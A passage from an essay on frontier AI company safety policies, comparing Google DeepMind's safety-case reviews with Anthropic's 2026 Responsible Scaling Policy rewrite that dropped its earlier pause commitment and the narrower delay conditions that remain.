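On paper, Google DeepMind accepts the principle for its more dangerous models. In February 2025, it announced that it would write a safety case for models with certain critical capabilities and make them generally available only if the appropriate corporate governance body approved the safety case (Google DeepMind, 2025). That September, it extended the reviews to large-scale internal use of models above certain thresholds (SiliconANGLE, 2025). But the company judges its own safety cases, and *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 version, finds the policy improved but still reliant on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

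Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. A February 2026 rewrite removed that commitment. The policy now says that a frontier developer "should make a strong argument" that catastrophic risk is contained, but this is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it alone. It argues that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

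Anthropic has replaced the old commitment with a report, published every three to six months, on its models' risks and whether it thinks the benefits justify them. The chief executive and a designated safety officer make the decision. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose the same danger anyway, the board and an oversight trust must also approve. That argument applies the comparative objective again, with the market as the benchmark. In its favour, the policy requires the company to admit when it thinks a model's risk is high in absolute terms.

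The person who led the rewrite defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, saying that some of the old requirements were distorting Anthropic's safety work. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it has broken its commitments. The change fits Greenblatt's prediction.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both limited to models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument for safety or no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong arguments for safety, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other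 cases. But if a rival is close behind and has weak protections, the situation the rewrite was meant to prepare for, the policy lets Anthropic release a model without a strong argument that it is safe.
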